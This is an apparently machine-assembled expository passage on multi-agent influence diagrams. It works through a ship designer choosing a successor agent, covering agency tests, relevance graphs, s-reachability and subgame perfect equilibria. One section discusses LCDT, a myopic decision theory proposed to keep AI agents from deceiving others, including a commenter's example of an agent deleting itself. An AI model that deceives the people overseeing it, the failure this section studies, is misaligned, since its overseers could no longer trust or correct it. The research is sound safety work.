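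Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start going left. The swap is a pre-policy intervention, and only this kind can reveal whether the mouse is an agent. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese in a single trial without warning, which is a post-policy intervention, the mouse will go right as usual.

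The ship example shows why a designer needs such a test. An output-only successor sails in all weather, as would a machine with its lever jammed at "sail", so records of past voyages could not distinguish them. The fine would, because an output-only successor that knows about it will wait in storms, while the jammed machine will still sail. A penalised design is worth 7.2 to the designer if the successor adapts, but only 3 if it is a jammed machine, because the same device then only reduces the damage. In that case, a chance node fixed at "always sails" is the better model.

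An earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly by stating an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this does not work when the system makes only one yes-or-no decision, because the description is already too short to shorten much. The ship's successor makes only one such decision. The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues still applies, but a designer that has not yet built the successor can run it only as a thought experiment.

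Whether the successor should be a chance node or a decision node can depend on what counts as part of the system. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its makers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally does not if it is frozen when training ends.

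The timing of a change can therefore determine which node the designer should use. Suppose the successor learns its policy by trial and error in a simulator and then keeps that policy permanently. If the designer fits the device before training, the successor can learn to wait in storms, and a decision node gives the right prediction. If the designer trains an output-only successor before adding the device, the successor will keep sailing in storms, even if its sensors register the device. The designer should then use a chance node with the trained policy as its table.

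### A designer that assumes it has no influence

A designer may also deliberately leave its influence on the successor out of the model. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 post, proposes a decision rule for this. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. A "lonely" CDT agent does the same, but first assumes that its act cannot influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. This is meant to prevent deception, since an agent that believes it cannot affect what others do has no reason to mislead them.

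In a diagram, the agent cuts the last link of every path from its own decision to another decision node. To predict what the other agents will do, it uses a fixed prior, a probability distribution over its own act that does not change with the act it is considering. It predicts that the other agents will behave as they would on average if its act were drawn from this prior.

The post has no ship, but the rule is easy to apply to one. The designer cuts the edge from Design to Choice. It keeps the edges from Design to its two utility nodes, so it still takes into account the building cost and the device's effect on storm damage. Suppose the prior puts all its weight on the three designs with a successor, and let $r$ be the weight on the output-only one. Since only output-only successors sail in storms, the designer expects any successor to sail in a storm with probability $r$. Its estimates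 for three values of $r$ are:

| Option | $r=0$ | $r=0.4$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-objective | 6.2 | 3.32 | −1 |
| Output-only | 8.2 | 5.32 | 1 |
| Penalised | 7.2 | 5.52 | 3 |
| No successor, wait | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Ordering the ship to sail without a successor is worth 1 in every column. When $r$ is 0, the lonely designer makes the same mistake as a designer with a fixed response table and builds the output-only successor. When $r$ is 0.4, it builds the penalised successor only because the device reduces storm damage. It does not expect the fine to change what the successor does. When $r$ is 1, it is sure that any successor would sail in a storm, so it builds none. It never builds the full-objective successor because it thinks that successor costs 2 more than the output-only one and behaves the same way.

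According to the post, the choice of prior makes no difference in any of its test problems. The prior can matter only if the agent can affect some later outcome without going through another agent, and another agent also influences that outcome. The ship example meets both conditions, because the designer's payoff from the voyage depends directly on the device and also on the successor's choice.

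The post's closest case to building a successor is self-modification, in which an agent chooses the algorithm its later self will run. A lonely agent sees no point in this, and the post assumes that it will do nothing because that takes the least effort. In the ship example, the choice depends on the effort and side benefits of the change. An output-only successor takes no effort to build, and when $r$ is 0 the lonely designer prefers it to building nothing. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent deletes itself to free up disk space because it assumes that its later self will still produce the same output. The reply was that the theory is meant to rule out deception, not to guarantee good choices, and that such an agent would reveal the fault during training, when people could still correct it.

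In the discussion under the post, one commenter accepts that a lonely agent would not set out to build other agents but argues that it might create them as a side effect. The commenter doubts that an agent can be completely indifferent to its influence on other agents and also reliably avoid creating them. The theory also does not rule out all long-term plans. The post describes an agent that starts a paperclip factory because its prior makes it likely that its later self will continue the work. This is possible as long as the first step does not have to work by influencing an agent.

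The theory also requires the agent to know which nodes are decisions, and the post acknowledges that its guarantees do not hold otherwise. If a lonely designer drew the ship's successor as a chance node with the correct table for every design, it would have no link to cut. It would predict each successor correctly and build the penalised one, because the fine makes that successor wait in storms. An ordinary designer with that table would build the same successor whichever kind of node it drew.

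## Testing which decision depends on which

Unlike a lonely designer, which ignores every link between its own decision and the successor's, an ordinary designer has to know which links matter. Its best design may depend on how the successor will behave, and the successor's best behaviour may depend on how the designer chooses among designs. Koller and Milch devised a test that checks for both kinds of dependence using only the arrows of the diagram, without needing the payoff values.

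### Strategic relevance

A decision $D'$ is strategically relevant to a decision $D$, and $D$ relies on $D'$, if the agent at $D$ needs to know the decision rule at $D'$ to find its own best rule. A decision rule is a whole plan, so knowing which option was chosen may not be enough to know the rule. For example, a successor that can see its design knows what the designer picked, but it may not know what the designer would have picked under different conditions.

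The formal definition needs one preliminary. A rule at $D$ is optimal for a policy profile $\pi$ if no other rule at $D$ gives its owner a higher expected utility while all the other rules stay as they are in $\pi$. Then $D$ relies on $D'$ if there are two policy profiles $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and a rule $\delta$ at $D$ such that:

- $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in the rule at $D'$;
- $\delta$ is optimal for $\pi$;
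- no rule that agrees with $\delta$ in every situation that has positive probability under $\pi$ is optimal for $\pi'$.

The last condition is longer than the one in Koller and Milch's 2001 paper, which requires only that $\delta$ itself is not optimal for $\pi'$. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) repeats the shorter version. The ship example shows what goes wrong without the longer one.

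Suppose the designer always builds full-objective successors, and the successor's rule is to sail in calm weather and wait in storms if it has the full objective, but to wait in all weather if it is output-only. This rule is optimal because the designer never builds an output-only successor, so that part of the rule doesn't affect the payoff. If the designer switches to output-only successors, the rule is no longer optimal, since the successor gets 6 when it could get 10. By the shorter definition, the successor therefore relies on the designer.

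That answer is wrong, because an output-only successor should sail whatever the designer's habits are. The rule's only fault was a careless entry for a situation that never arose. The longer condition allows such entries to be corrected before the comparison. The corrected rule agrees with the old one in every situation that arose under the old one, and it is optimal after the switch, so the successor does not rely on the designer.

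### The s-reachability test

When an agent decides at $D$, it knows the values $pa_D$ of the node's parents and can consider each option $d$ in turn. Koller and Milch show that a rule is optimal exactly when, in every situation with positive probability, it picks only options that maximise

$$\sum_{U}\sum_{pa_U}U(pa_U)\,\Pr(pa_U\mid d,pa_D),$$

where $U$ runs over the agent's own utility nodes downstream of $D$. The agent can leave out its other utility nodes because nothing it does at $D$ affects them. The rule at $D'$ can enter this sum only through the conditional probabilities, so the question becomes whether a different table at $D'$ could change them. Geiger, Verma and Pearl had solved that problem for Bayesian networks in 1990, and Koller and Milch adapted their solution:

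1. Add a new parent to $D'$, a dummy node whose values are the possible rules at $D'$.
2. Treat $D$ and all its parents as known.
3. Find the utility nodes that belong to the agent at $D$ and lie downstream of $D$.
4. Look for an open path from the dummy to any of those utility nodes.

If there is such a path, $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$. In symbols, with $\hat{D}'$ for the dummy, $U^i$ for the agent's utility nodes and $\mathrm{Desc}_D$ for everything downstream of $D$, the condition is

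$$\hat{D}'\not\perp\; U^i\cap \mathrm{Desc}_D \;\mid\; D,\,Pa_D,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "not d-separated from".

The test is sound, meaning that if $D'$ is not s-reachable from $D$, then $D$ does not rely on $D'$, whatever numbers the diagram contains. It is also complete, but in a weaker sense. If $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$, then some choice of numbers for the same graph makes $D$ rely on $D'$, though the modeller's own numbers may not. For example, if every successor cost 100 to build, the designer would build none regardless of what a successor would do, even though the arrows would be the same. Koller and Milch point out that no test based on the graph alone can be more precise.

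S-reachability, unlike d-separation, can hold in only one direction, so each pair of decisions needs a test in each direction. Larger groups don't need separate tests, because Koller and Milch prove that if a decision relies on none of several others individually, it does not rely on them together either.

The results go into a relevance graph, which has one node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. The Bayes-Ball algorithm finds everything that is s-reachable from one decision in time proportional to the number of nodes in the MAID. Repeating this for every decision builds the whole relevance graph in time at most quadratic in that number. For the ship, this takes two searches of a six-node MAID. Listing the deterministic policy profiles instead would mean going through 5,120 of them (five designs times $2^{10}$ rules for a successor with ten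 situations to plan for).

### The ship as defined

To test whether the designer relies on the successor, attach the dummy to Choice and treat Design as known. The designer's utility nodes, Voyage and Building cost, are both downstream of Design. The path

dummy → Choice → Voyage

is a chain whose middle node is unknown, so it is open and the designer relies on the successor. The numbers bear this out. The penalised successor is the designer's best choice at 7.2, but if output-only successors waited in storms, they would be worth 8.2 and the designer should build one of those.

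For the opposite direction, attach the dummy to Design. The successor knows Weather and Design when it acts, and the test also treats Choice as known. The only utility node to reach is the successor's payoff. Eight paths lead there from the dummy. The shortest is

dummy → Design → Successor's payoff,

and the others make detours through Choice, Weather or Voyage. All eight leave Design along an arrow that points away from it, which makes Design the middle of a chain. Since the successor knows its design, that one node blocks every path. The successor doesn't rely on the designer, and the relevance graph has a single arrow, from Design to Choice.

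In *Equilibrium Refinements*, Hammond and colleagues find the same pattern in a game between two taxis. The first taxi stops outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one, and the second sees where it has stopped before choosing. The second taxi needs only this observation, but the first has to predict what the second will do, because sharing a hotel reduces its chance of a fare.

### A hidden device

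Now suppose the designer hides the penalty device. The successor then observes Weather and Appearance, a node for what it can see of its design, but not Design itself.

The designer still relies on the successor, because the path through Choice to Voyage is open as before. The change is in the other direction. The path

dummy → Design → Successor's payoff

has an unknown middle node this time, so it is open. Appearance is known, but it isn't on this path and cannot block it. Each decision now relies on the other, and the relevance graph has a cycle.

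The successor's best choice depends on the designer's rule. Let $p$ be the probability, given that rule, that a successor that looks output-only has the device. In a storm, such a successor expects $10-5p$ from sailing and 6 from waiting, so it should sail if $p$ is below 0.8 and wait if it is above. The designer would rather leave the device out if the successor is going to wait, because an output-only successor is then worth 8.2 and a penalised one 7.2. Neither rule can be worked out before the other, which makes this version harder to solve.

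Different numbers could remove the dependence without changing the graph. With a fine of 3 instead of 5, sailing in a storm would be worth at least 7 to the successor whether or not it had the device, so it would always sail, whatever the designer's rule. The test would still report a cycle. A designer that finds a cycle should check the payoffs before concluding that the two decisions have to be solved together.

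### A hull that carries information

An agent can rely on a decision even when it can observe that decision. Koller and Milch illustrate this with a card game. One player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees only the bet before deciding whether to bet too. To know what the bet reveals about the card, the second player must know which cards the first player bets on.

The same thing can happen in the ship example. Suppose the designer knows tonight what the weather will be. Every successor it can build is full-objective, and the designer chooses only between a light hull and a heavy one, which cost the same and don't affect anyone's payoff. The successor sees its hull but can't observe the weather. The diagram has information edges from Weather to Hull and from Hull to Choice, and both agents' payoffs depend on Weather and Choice.

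Attach the dummy to Hull and treat Hull and Choice as known. The path

dummy → Hull → Choice → Successor's payoff

is blocked, since Hull is the known middle node of a chain. But there is another path:

dummy → Hull ← Weather → Successor's payoff.

Here Hull is a collider, and knowing a collider opens the path. Weather is the middle of a fork and the successor does not know it, so Weather does not block the path either. The successor relies on the designer because it observes the designer's choice. In the ship as defined, Design's only parent is the dummy, so Design cannot be a collider on any path from the dummy.

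If the probability of a storm is $s$, the successor expects $10(1-s)-20s=10-30s$ from sailing and $6(1-s)+4s=6-2s$ from waiting. Sailing is better if $s$ is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Now consider a successor that finds itself with a light hull:

- If the designer builds light hulls only for calm weather, $s$ is 0 and the successor should sail.
- If the designer always builds light hulls, the hull carries no information, $s$ is still 0.3 and the successor should wait.
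- If the designer builds a light hull whenever the weather will be calm and also for a fraction $x$ of storms, then $s=0.3x/(0.7+0.3x)$, and the successor should sail if $x$ is below 7/18, or about 39 per cent.

The successor sees the same light hull in all three cases, so it needs the designer's rule to know what the hull means. The designer also relies on the successor, through the usual path from Choice to Voyage. If the successor sails when it sees a light hull, the designer should build light hulls for calm weather, and if the successor waits, the designer should build them for storms. The relevance graph therefore has a cycle. The hiring game has one for a similar reason, as Hammond and colleagues note, because the firm can infer something about temperament from a degree only if hard workers and lazy workers make different choices about studying.

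Letting the successor observe the weather would break this cycle. That observation blocks the path at the fork, so the successor could disregard its hull. Koller and Milch describe a similar case in which one agent cannot see the other's decision but does see the only chance node through which that decision affects it. They call this information "perfect enough". In their poisoned-tree example, the neighbour Bob can see whether the tree is sick, which is all he needs to know to decide whether to call the tree doctor.

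### A hidden choice that concerns only the designer

Hiding a decision from the successor does not always create a cycle. Suppose the designer has already chosen an output-only successor without a penalty device. Its one remaining choice is whether to reinforce the ship, which costs 1 and reduces the designer's loss if the ship sails in a storm from 20 to 10. The successor cannot see whether the ship is reinforced, and its payoff is the same either way.

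Reinforcement has arrows to Voyage and Building cost and to nothing else. A path from its dummy to the successor's payoff has to go through Voyage, for example

dummy → Reinforcement → Voyage ← Choice → Successor's payoff.

Voyage is a collider with no descendants, and nobody knows its value when the successor chooses. It therefore blocks this path and every similar one, so the successor does not rely on the designer. The designer does rely on the successor. If the successor always sails, reinforcement saves 10 in every storm, or 3 on average, which is well above its cost of 1. If the successor waited in storms, reinforcement would save nothing.

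So the successor may rely on the designer's rule even when it sees the hull, and may not rely on it even when the reinforcement is hidden. To avoid a cycle, the designer needs to check whether its hidden choice affects the successor's payoff, and whether its visible choice reveals something else that does.

### Observations that an agent can ignore

A similar test finds observations that are useless to the agent that makes them. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, call an observation ignorable at a decision if the agent has an optimal rule that does not use it, whatever the probabilities, the utilities and the rules at other decisions. This holds if, given the decision and its other parents, there is no open path from the observation to the agent's utility nodes downstream of the decision.

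If the designer let the successor see the reinforcement, the successor could ignore it, because every path from Reinforcement to the successor's payoff is blocked. Removing that information edge cuts the successor's situations from four to two and its deterministic rules from 16 to 4. The reduction is much larger in an example from Milch and Koller, where landowners along a new road each put up one of three kinds of building after seeing everything built further north. A landowner in the tenth row has to plan for $3^{19}$ situations, more than a billion. Removing the irrelevant information edges reduces that number to 27.

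Their procedure for the road deletes every information edge, then restores those that an agent could use. This matters when two agents see the same irrelevant fact, such as which of two restaurants has the prettier sign. Neither can safely ignore the sign as long as the other might act on it, so checking the edges one at a time removes neither. Once both edges are deleted, neither agent would gain from having its own edge restored.

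If no agent's own decisions rely on one another in a cycle, every Nash equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also one of the original. But the smaller diagram can lack an equilibrium that every agent would have preferred. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, a robot knows which restaurant has better food but cares only about eating where a film star eats. The star wants the better food and can see where the robot goes. Both do best if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. But the robot's knowledge of the food is ignorable, because a star who always follows the robot will also follow it to a restaurant chosen at random. Once the edge representing that knowledge is removed, the star can't learn about the food from the robot's choice.

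A designer that simplifies its model in this way could discard a useful signal to its successor. Before removing an observation that seems useless for making a decision, the designer should check whether the successor can learn anything from that decision.

### From decisions to every node

The dummy parent works equally well on chance and utility nodes. Hammond and colleagues call a chance or utility node probabilistically relevant to a decision if changing the node's probabilities or payoffs can change the set of optimal rules for that decision. Their extended test, r-reachability, has the same steps as s-reachability, except that the dummy parent can be added to any node.

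Applied to the ship as defined, it gives the following direct dependences:

| Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Designer's rule at Design | the successor's rule, the probability of a storm, the designer's two payoff functions |
| Successor's rule at Choice | the successor's payoff function |

The successor sees the weather, so it doesn't need to know the probability of a storm, but in the hull version it does. If that probability were only 0.1, which is below 1/7, a successor whose designer always built light hulls should sail instead of waiting.

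The successor's payoff function is not in the designer's row. The only path from a dummy parent of Successor's payoff to Voyage goes through Successor's payoff, which blocks the path because it is an unobserved collider. A designer that already knows the successor's decision rule therefore doesn't need to know the successor's payoffs. This is why modelling the successor as a chance node with the correct table for every design gave the right answer.

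In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues draw these dependences in a mechanised graph. The graph adds arrows between the extra parents that hold the tables, payoff functions and decision rules, to show what each rule depends on. For the ship, one such sequence is

successor's payoff function → successor's rule → designer's rule.

Suppose the fine falls from 5 to 3. A penalised successor now gets 7 for sailing in a storm, so its rule changes from waiting to sailing. The device still limits the designer's loss from sailing in a storm to 10, so the penalised design is now worth 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 instead of 7.2. The designer should build a full-objective successor, which is worth 6.2. A designer that used a fixed response table would still expect 7.2 from the penalised design, because the table in effect deletes the arrow from the successor's payoff function to its rule.

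With a Design node, one payoff function covers all the designs, so choosing another design changes only which part of the function applies.

The arrows between rules also depend on how the modeller assumes agents choose. Hammond and colleagues show that more arrows appear if each rule only has to be a best response to the others and need not make sense in situations that never arise. In the ship example as defined, the successor's rule would then also depend on the designer's rule and on the probability of a storm, because these determine which situations arise. The condition about zero probabilities was meant to exclude this dependence.

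### Conventions and misprints

Papers differ on which way the arrows in a relevance graph point. In Koller and Milch's 2001 paper and in *Equilibrium Refinements*, as here, an arrow runs from a decision to the decision it relies on. Koller and Milch reversed the arrows in the 2003 journal version of their paper, and Milch and Koller explain that they did so to make parents in a relevance graph more like parents in a Bayesian network. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses the reversed direction, which is why the sequence above starts with the payoff function. It also swaps the two sides of the phrase "s-reachable from". A cycle remains a cycle under either convention, but a reader who mistakes the direction of a single arrow would conclude that the successor relies on the designer, when in fact the designer relies on the successor.

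Text extracted automatically from the preprint of *Equilibrium Refinements* loses the stroke through the "not d-separated" symbol in Definition 8. A node then appears r-reachable when the dummy is d-separated from the agent's utility nodes, which is the reverse of the correct condition. The published version by Hammond and colleagues has the correct symbol.

Two other slips also appear in the published version. Under its definition of d-separation, a collider blocks a path unless the collider and all its descendants are known, but knowing any one of them is enough to stop the collider from blocking the path. Applied literally to the hull version, this definition would block the path through Hull and hide the cycle. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* states the rule for colliders correctly.

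Both papers also state the condition about zero probabilities with the second profile, $\pi'$, when it should use the first, $\pi$. As printed, the condition excludes nothing. Two rules that agree in every situation with positive probability under $\pi'$ give the same expected utility under $\pi'$, so if one is not optimal, neither is the other. The successor in the ship as defined would then count as relying on the designer, which would contradict the soundness of the test.

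### Relevance graphs in multi-agent learning

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance graphs to predict when several agents can learn to cooperate by trial and error. When agents have to coordinate without outside help, the relevance graph has cycles. Agents that learn separately may fail to find matching policies, because each one's best policy depends on policies that are still changing. One remedy is to train the agents together. Liu and colleagues propose giving a guidance signal to just one agent instead. In their diagrams, this removes the cycles from the relevance graph.

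They tested the prediction in a navigation task where agents move simultaneously and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with incomplete information. With the guidance, agents that learned separately did about as well in the navigation task as agents trained together by a standard method, and as well or better in Hanabi. These results fit the prediction, but the guidance also gives one agent extra information about what to aim for, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from removing the cycles.

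## Solving the game from the successor's decision backwards

In the ship example, the designer relies on the successor's rule, but the successor doesn't rely on any other agent's. The designer can therefore work out what each kind of successor would do before comparing the designs. This is backward induction, which usually works through a game tree from the last move to the first. The relevance graph makes the same procedure possible on a MAID.

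### Subgames

Backward induction starts with a part of the game that an agent can solve without knowing the rest. In *Equilibrium Refinements*, Hammond and colleagues define such a part, a subgame, as a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- If two nodes are in the set, so is every node on a directed path from one to the other.
- If a decision is in the set, so is every node that is r-reachable from it.

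The first condition keeps the probabilities consistent, because a set that contained a cause and its indirect effect but nothing in between would lose the link between them. The second condition adds everything that could change the best rule at a decision.

In the ship example, the only node r-reachable from Choice is Successor's payoff, and an arrow joins the two, so this pair is a subgame. Choice, Weather, Voyage and Building cost are r-reachable from Design, and Choice brings in Successor's payoff, so any subgame containing Design is the whole diagram. The whole diagram is always a subgame of itself, and any smaller subgame is called proper. Adding Weather or Voyage to the pair would also give a proper subgame, but it would contain no further decision, so the designer needs to solve only the pair.

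Solving the pair also requires values for Weather and Design, the outside nodes with arrows into the pair. These have 2 × 5 = 10 combinations of values, so the pair gives ten small games. For example, in the game for a penalised successor in a storm, only two entries of the successor's payoff table remain, 5 for sailing and 6 for waiting.

A policy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the ship example, the profile must be a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in each of the ten small games. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024), an Oxford thesis that restates and extends this theory, requires this only in subgames that some policy profile could reach. All ten small games can be reached, because the designer could choose any design and either kind of weather may occur, so the two definitions agree here.

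### The ship, step by step

The first step is to find the successor's best act in each small game. Write $S(w,d,c)$ for the successor's payoff when the weather is $w$, the design is $d$ and the choice is $c$. The best act is

$$c^*(w,d)=\arg\max_{c}\,S(w,d,c).$$

For the three designs with a successor, this takes six comparisons:

| Design | Calm: sail or wait | Best act | Storm: sail or wait | Best act |
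|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-objective | 10 or 6 | sail | −20 or 4 | wait |
| Output-only | 10 or 6 | sail | 10 or 6 | sail |
| Penalised | 10 or 6 | sail | 5 or 6 | wait |

In the other four small games there is no successor. The payoff is 0 either way, so any entry will do.

The second step is to write these acts into Choice as its table, which turns it into a chance node and leaves Design as the only decision. With $V$ for the voyage payoff and $k$ for the building cost, as before, the designer picks

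$$d^*=\arg\max_{d}\Big[\sum_{w}P(w)\,V\big(w,d,c^*(w,d)\big)-k(d)\Big].$$

The sums are:

| Design | Calm | Storm | Building cost | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Full-objective | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| No successor, wait | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Output-only | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × (−20) = −6 | 0 | 1 |
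| No successor, sail | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × (−20) = −6 | 0 | 1 |

The designer should build the penalised successor. It sails in calm weather and waits in storms, so it never pays the fine.

This solution took six comparisons of two numbers and one comparison of five. An exhaustive search would have checked 5,120 deterministic policy profiles. Working backwards takes less work because it solves the successor's ten situations one at a time, instead of listing every combination of decisions across them.

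### A threat that the successor would not carry out

Nash equilibrium alone would not tell the designer what to build. Suppose the menu contains only the output-only and penalised designs, and the successor has the following policy. Without the device, it sails in all weather. With the device, it waits in calm weather and sails in storms. The penalised design is then worth

$$0.7\times 6+0.3\times(-10)-1=4.2-3-1=0.2$$

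to the designer. The output-only design is worth 1, so the designer builds that.

This is a Nash equilibrium. The designer would lose 0.8 by fitting the device, and the successor can't gain from a different policy because it already gets its maximum payoff of 10 in any weather. The successor's strange plan for sailing with the device doesn't lower its payoff because the designer never fits one.

If the designer did fit a penalty, the successor would do worse by following its policy. It would get 6 for waiting in calm weather instead of 10 for sailing, and 5 for sailing in a storm instead of 6 for waiting. The two designs and two kinds of weather make four subgames, and the policy is not a best response in two of them. Game theorists call such policies non-credible threats, and Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium for game trees in 1965 to exclude them. In the only subgame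 perfect equilibrium of the two-design game, the designer builds the penalised successor, which sails in calm weather and waits in storms, and the designer gets 7.2.

"Threat" is a loose word here, since no successor exists when the designer chooses. The designer wrongly predicts what a penalised successor would do. Experience would not correct this prediction, because a designer that expects 0.2 from the device never installs it and so never sees how the successor would respond.

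The threat would be credible only if the successor had already learned this policy and could no longer adapt. In that case, the penalised design would be worth 0.2.

The same threat does less damage on the full menu, because the designer would turn to the full-objective successor and get 6.2. Even if the successor had a bad plan for every design, the designer could build nothing, keep the ship in harbour and get 5.4, so no Nash equilibrium of the full game can give the designer less than 5.4.

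Empty threats can help the agent that makes them. An output-only successor always gets 10, while a penalised one that acts in its own interest expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The second taxi in Hammond and colleagues' game can benefit in the same way. If it plans to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, the first taxi should take the cheap one. The threat is empty because, if the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, the second would get 3 from the cheap hotel and only 2 from sharing the expensive one.

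An example from Fox shows that such a plan can also hurt the agent that has it. One warehouse robot fulfils orders, either quickly with some risk of breaking things or slowly with none. A second robot sees which it does and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs any damage but may obstruct the first robot. The expected payoffs, with the first robot's listed first, are:

| First robot | Second robot patrols | Second robot does not patrol |
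|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

If the second robot always patrols, the first does best by being quick. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the second robot gets 5. But a threat to patrol after a slow start is not credible, because the second robot would get 6 by not patrolling. If the second robot patrolled only when the first was quick, the first would get 2 either way. The first robot might then go slowly, and the second would get 6.

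The relevance graph also shows why Nash equilibrium allows these threats. Fox points out that what counts as a subgame depends on how the modeller assumes agents choose. If the successor's rule only has to be a best response overall, it depends on the designer's rule. Any subgame that contains Choice must then also contain Design, and therefore the whole diagram, so there is no smaller game in which the threat could be ruled out.

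### Larger games and mutual dependence

The same method works for any number of decisions if the relevance graph has no cycle. The modeller starts with a decision that relies on no other, finds its best rule and fixes it. The modeller then does the same for a decision that relies only on those already fixed, and continues until every decision has a rule.

Decisions need not be solved in the reverse of the order in which they are made. Hammond and colleagues give a diagram in which an agent can solve the earlier decision without knowing the decision rule used at the later one. In the ship example, if the designer were a shipyard that was paid a fixed price for each successor and had no stake in the voyage, it could choose its design without predicting what the successor would do.

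When the relevance graph has a cycle, the modeller solves the decisions in the cycle together as a group. Two decisions belong to the same group if following the arrows leads from each to the other. Replacing each group with a single node gives what Hammond and colleagues call the condensed relevance graph. This graph has no cycles, because any groups that formed a cycle would already be one group. The modeller can therefore work backwards from group to group, as in Koller and Milch's original method.

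In the original version of Koller and Milch's road example, two landowners in each row build on opposite sides of the road after seeing only what stands immediately to the north of them. The two decisions in a row rely on each other, so they form a group. With three rows, the method solves the third row first, then the second, then the first, so it never handles all six landowners at once. In the ship with a hidden device, Design and Choice are the only decisions and form a single group, so grouping doesn't help.

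The algorithm of Hammond and colleagues starts with placeholder rules that give every option some probability, then works through the subgames from smallest to largest, replacing the placeholders with best responses. For a single decision, it picks the option with the highest expected utility in each situation. For a group of decisions, it converts the subgame into a game tree and solves it with Gambit, an existing program.

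The tree for a group grows exponentially with the number of decisions in the group and the number of things the agents observe, so small groups help. Fox measured the benefit with games in which all the agents place a coin heads or tails at the same time. The first agent gets 1 if all the coins show heads and 0 otherwise. The others play in pairs, where one wins if the pair's coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each pair is a subgame in the MAID, but the game tree has no proper subgames. With nine agents, finding an equilibrium was about a thousand times faster from the MAID than from the tree. These games suit the method unusually well, and Fox expects the MAID and the tree to take similar times when neither has a proper subgame.

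Fox says that a MAID whose relevance graph has no cycles has sufficient information, and proves that it always has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Each step of the proof leaves one agent with one decision, which always has a best option. If several options tie for best, the agent can choose any of them. Fox gives the hiring game as an example, but this seems to be a mistake, since its relevance graph has a cycle. The hiring game does have equilibria in which no agent randomises, but they don't follow from the theorem.

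A weaker condition, sufficient recall, requires only that no agent's own decisions rely on one another in a cycle. It guarantees that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists, although the agents may have to randomise. Without sufficient recall, there may be no such equilibrium. The ship meets both conditions.

### The same game as a tree

The ship example can also be drawn as a game tree. Hammond and colleagues prove that converting a game between a MAID and a tree, in either direction, preserves its Nash equilibria, apart from differences in situations that cannot arise or do not matter. They also prove that every subgame of the tree has an equivalent in the MAID, so every subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID is also one in the tree.

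Fox adds a small correction to the second result. A subgame of the MAID may leave out payoffs that earlier choices have already settled, such as the ship's building cost. An agent's total payoff in the subgame then differs from its total in the tree by a constant, which doesn't change the agent's best choices.

The tree and the MAID give the same solution for the ship. In the tree, the successor knows both the design and the weather when it chooses, so a separate subgame begins at each of its six decision points. The threat fails in the tree for the same reason as in the MAID.

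The converse of the result about subgame perfect equilibria does not hold, because a MAID can have subgames that the tree lacks. A subgame of a tree is a branch that does not split any information set, meaning that if it contains one history, it also contains every history that the deciding agent cannot tell apart from it. A fact the agent does not observe can therefore prevent a branch from being a subgame, even if that fact has no bearing on the agent's decision. A subgame of a MAID excludes the same fact unless it is r-reachable from the decision.

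A poster by Hammond and colleagues shows the consequence with another taxi game. A driver offers a journey at full price or at a discount, and the customer accepts or refuses. If the customer accepts, a full-price journey gives the driver 2 and the customer 1, while a discounted journey gives the driver 1 and the customer 2. On half of all days, the driver has given too few journeys and pays a penalty of 1 if the customer refuses. Only the driver knows which kind of day it is.

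In one Nash equilibrium, the customer would refuse the full price, so the driver always offers the discount. (The poster reverses the customer's condition, so that the customer would refuse the discount instead.) The threat is empty because a customer who refuses the full price forgoes a payoff of 1 and gains nothing. The game tree has no proper subgame that could show this, since the customer cannot tell the two kinds of day apart. In the MAID, the kind of day affects only the driver's payoff, so the customer's decision and payoff form a subgame. Of the three pure-strategy equilibria, only the one in which the driver charges full price and the customer accepts any offer is subgame perfect.

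A small change to the ship example produces the same result. Suppose that before choosing a design, the designer learns that it owes a harbour fee of either 0 or 2, which it must pay whatever it does. The successor never learns the amount. The fee changes nobody's best choice, but it leaves the tree without proper subgames. On the two-design menu, the equilibrium in which the designer gives up the device would count as subgame perfect in the tree. The MAID still excludes it, because the fee is not r-reachable from Choice.

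A careful modeller would leave such a fee out of the tree. Trembling hand perfection would also remove the threat. This stricter test requires each policy to remain a best response when other agents occasionally make mistakes. Hammond and colleagues prove that it gives the same results for a tree and its MAID. The MAID's advantage is that the simpler test is enough here and the arrows show which unseen facts an agent can disregard.

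### Software

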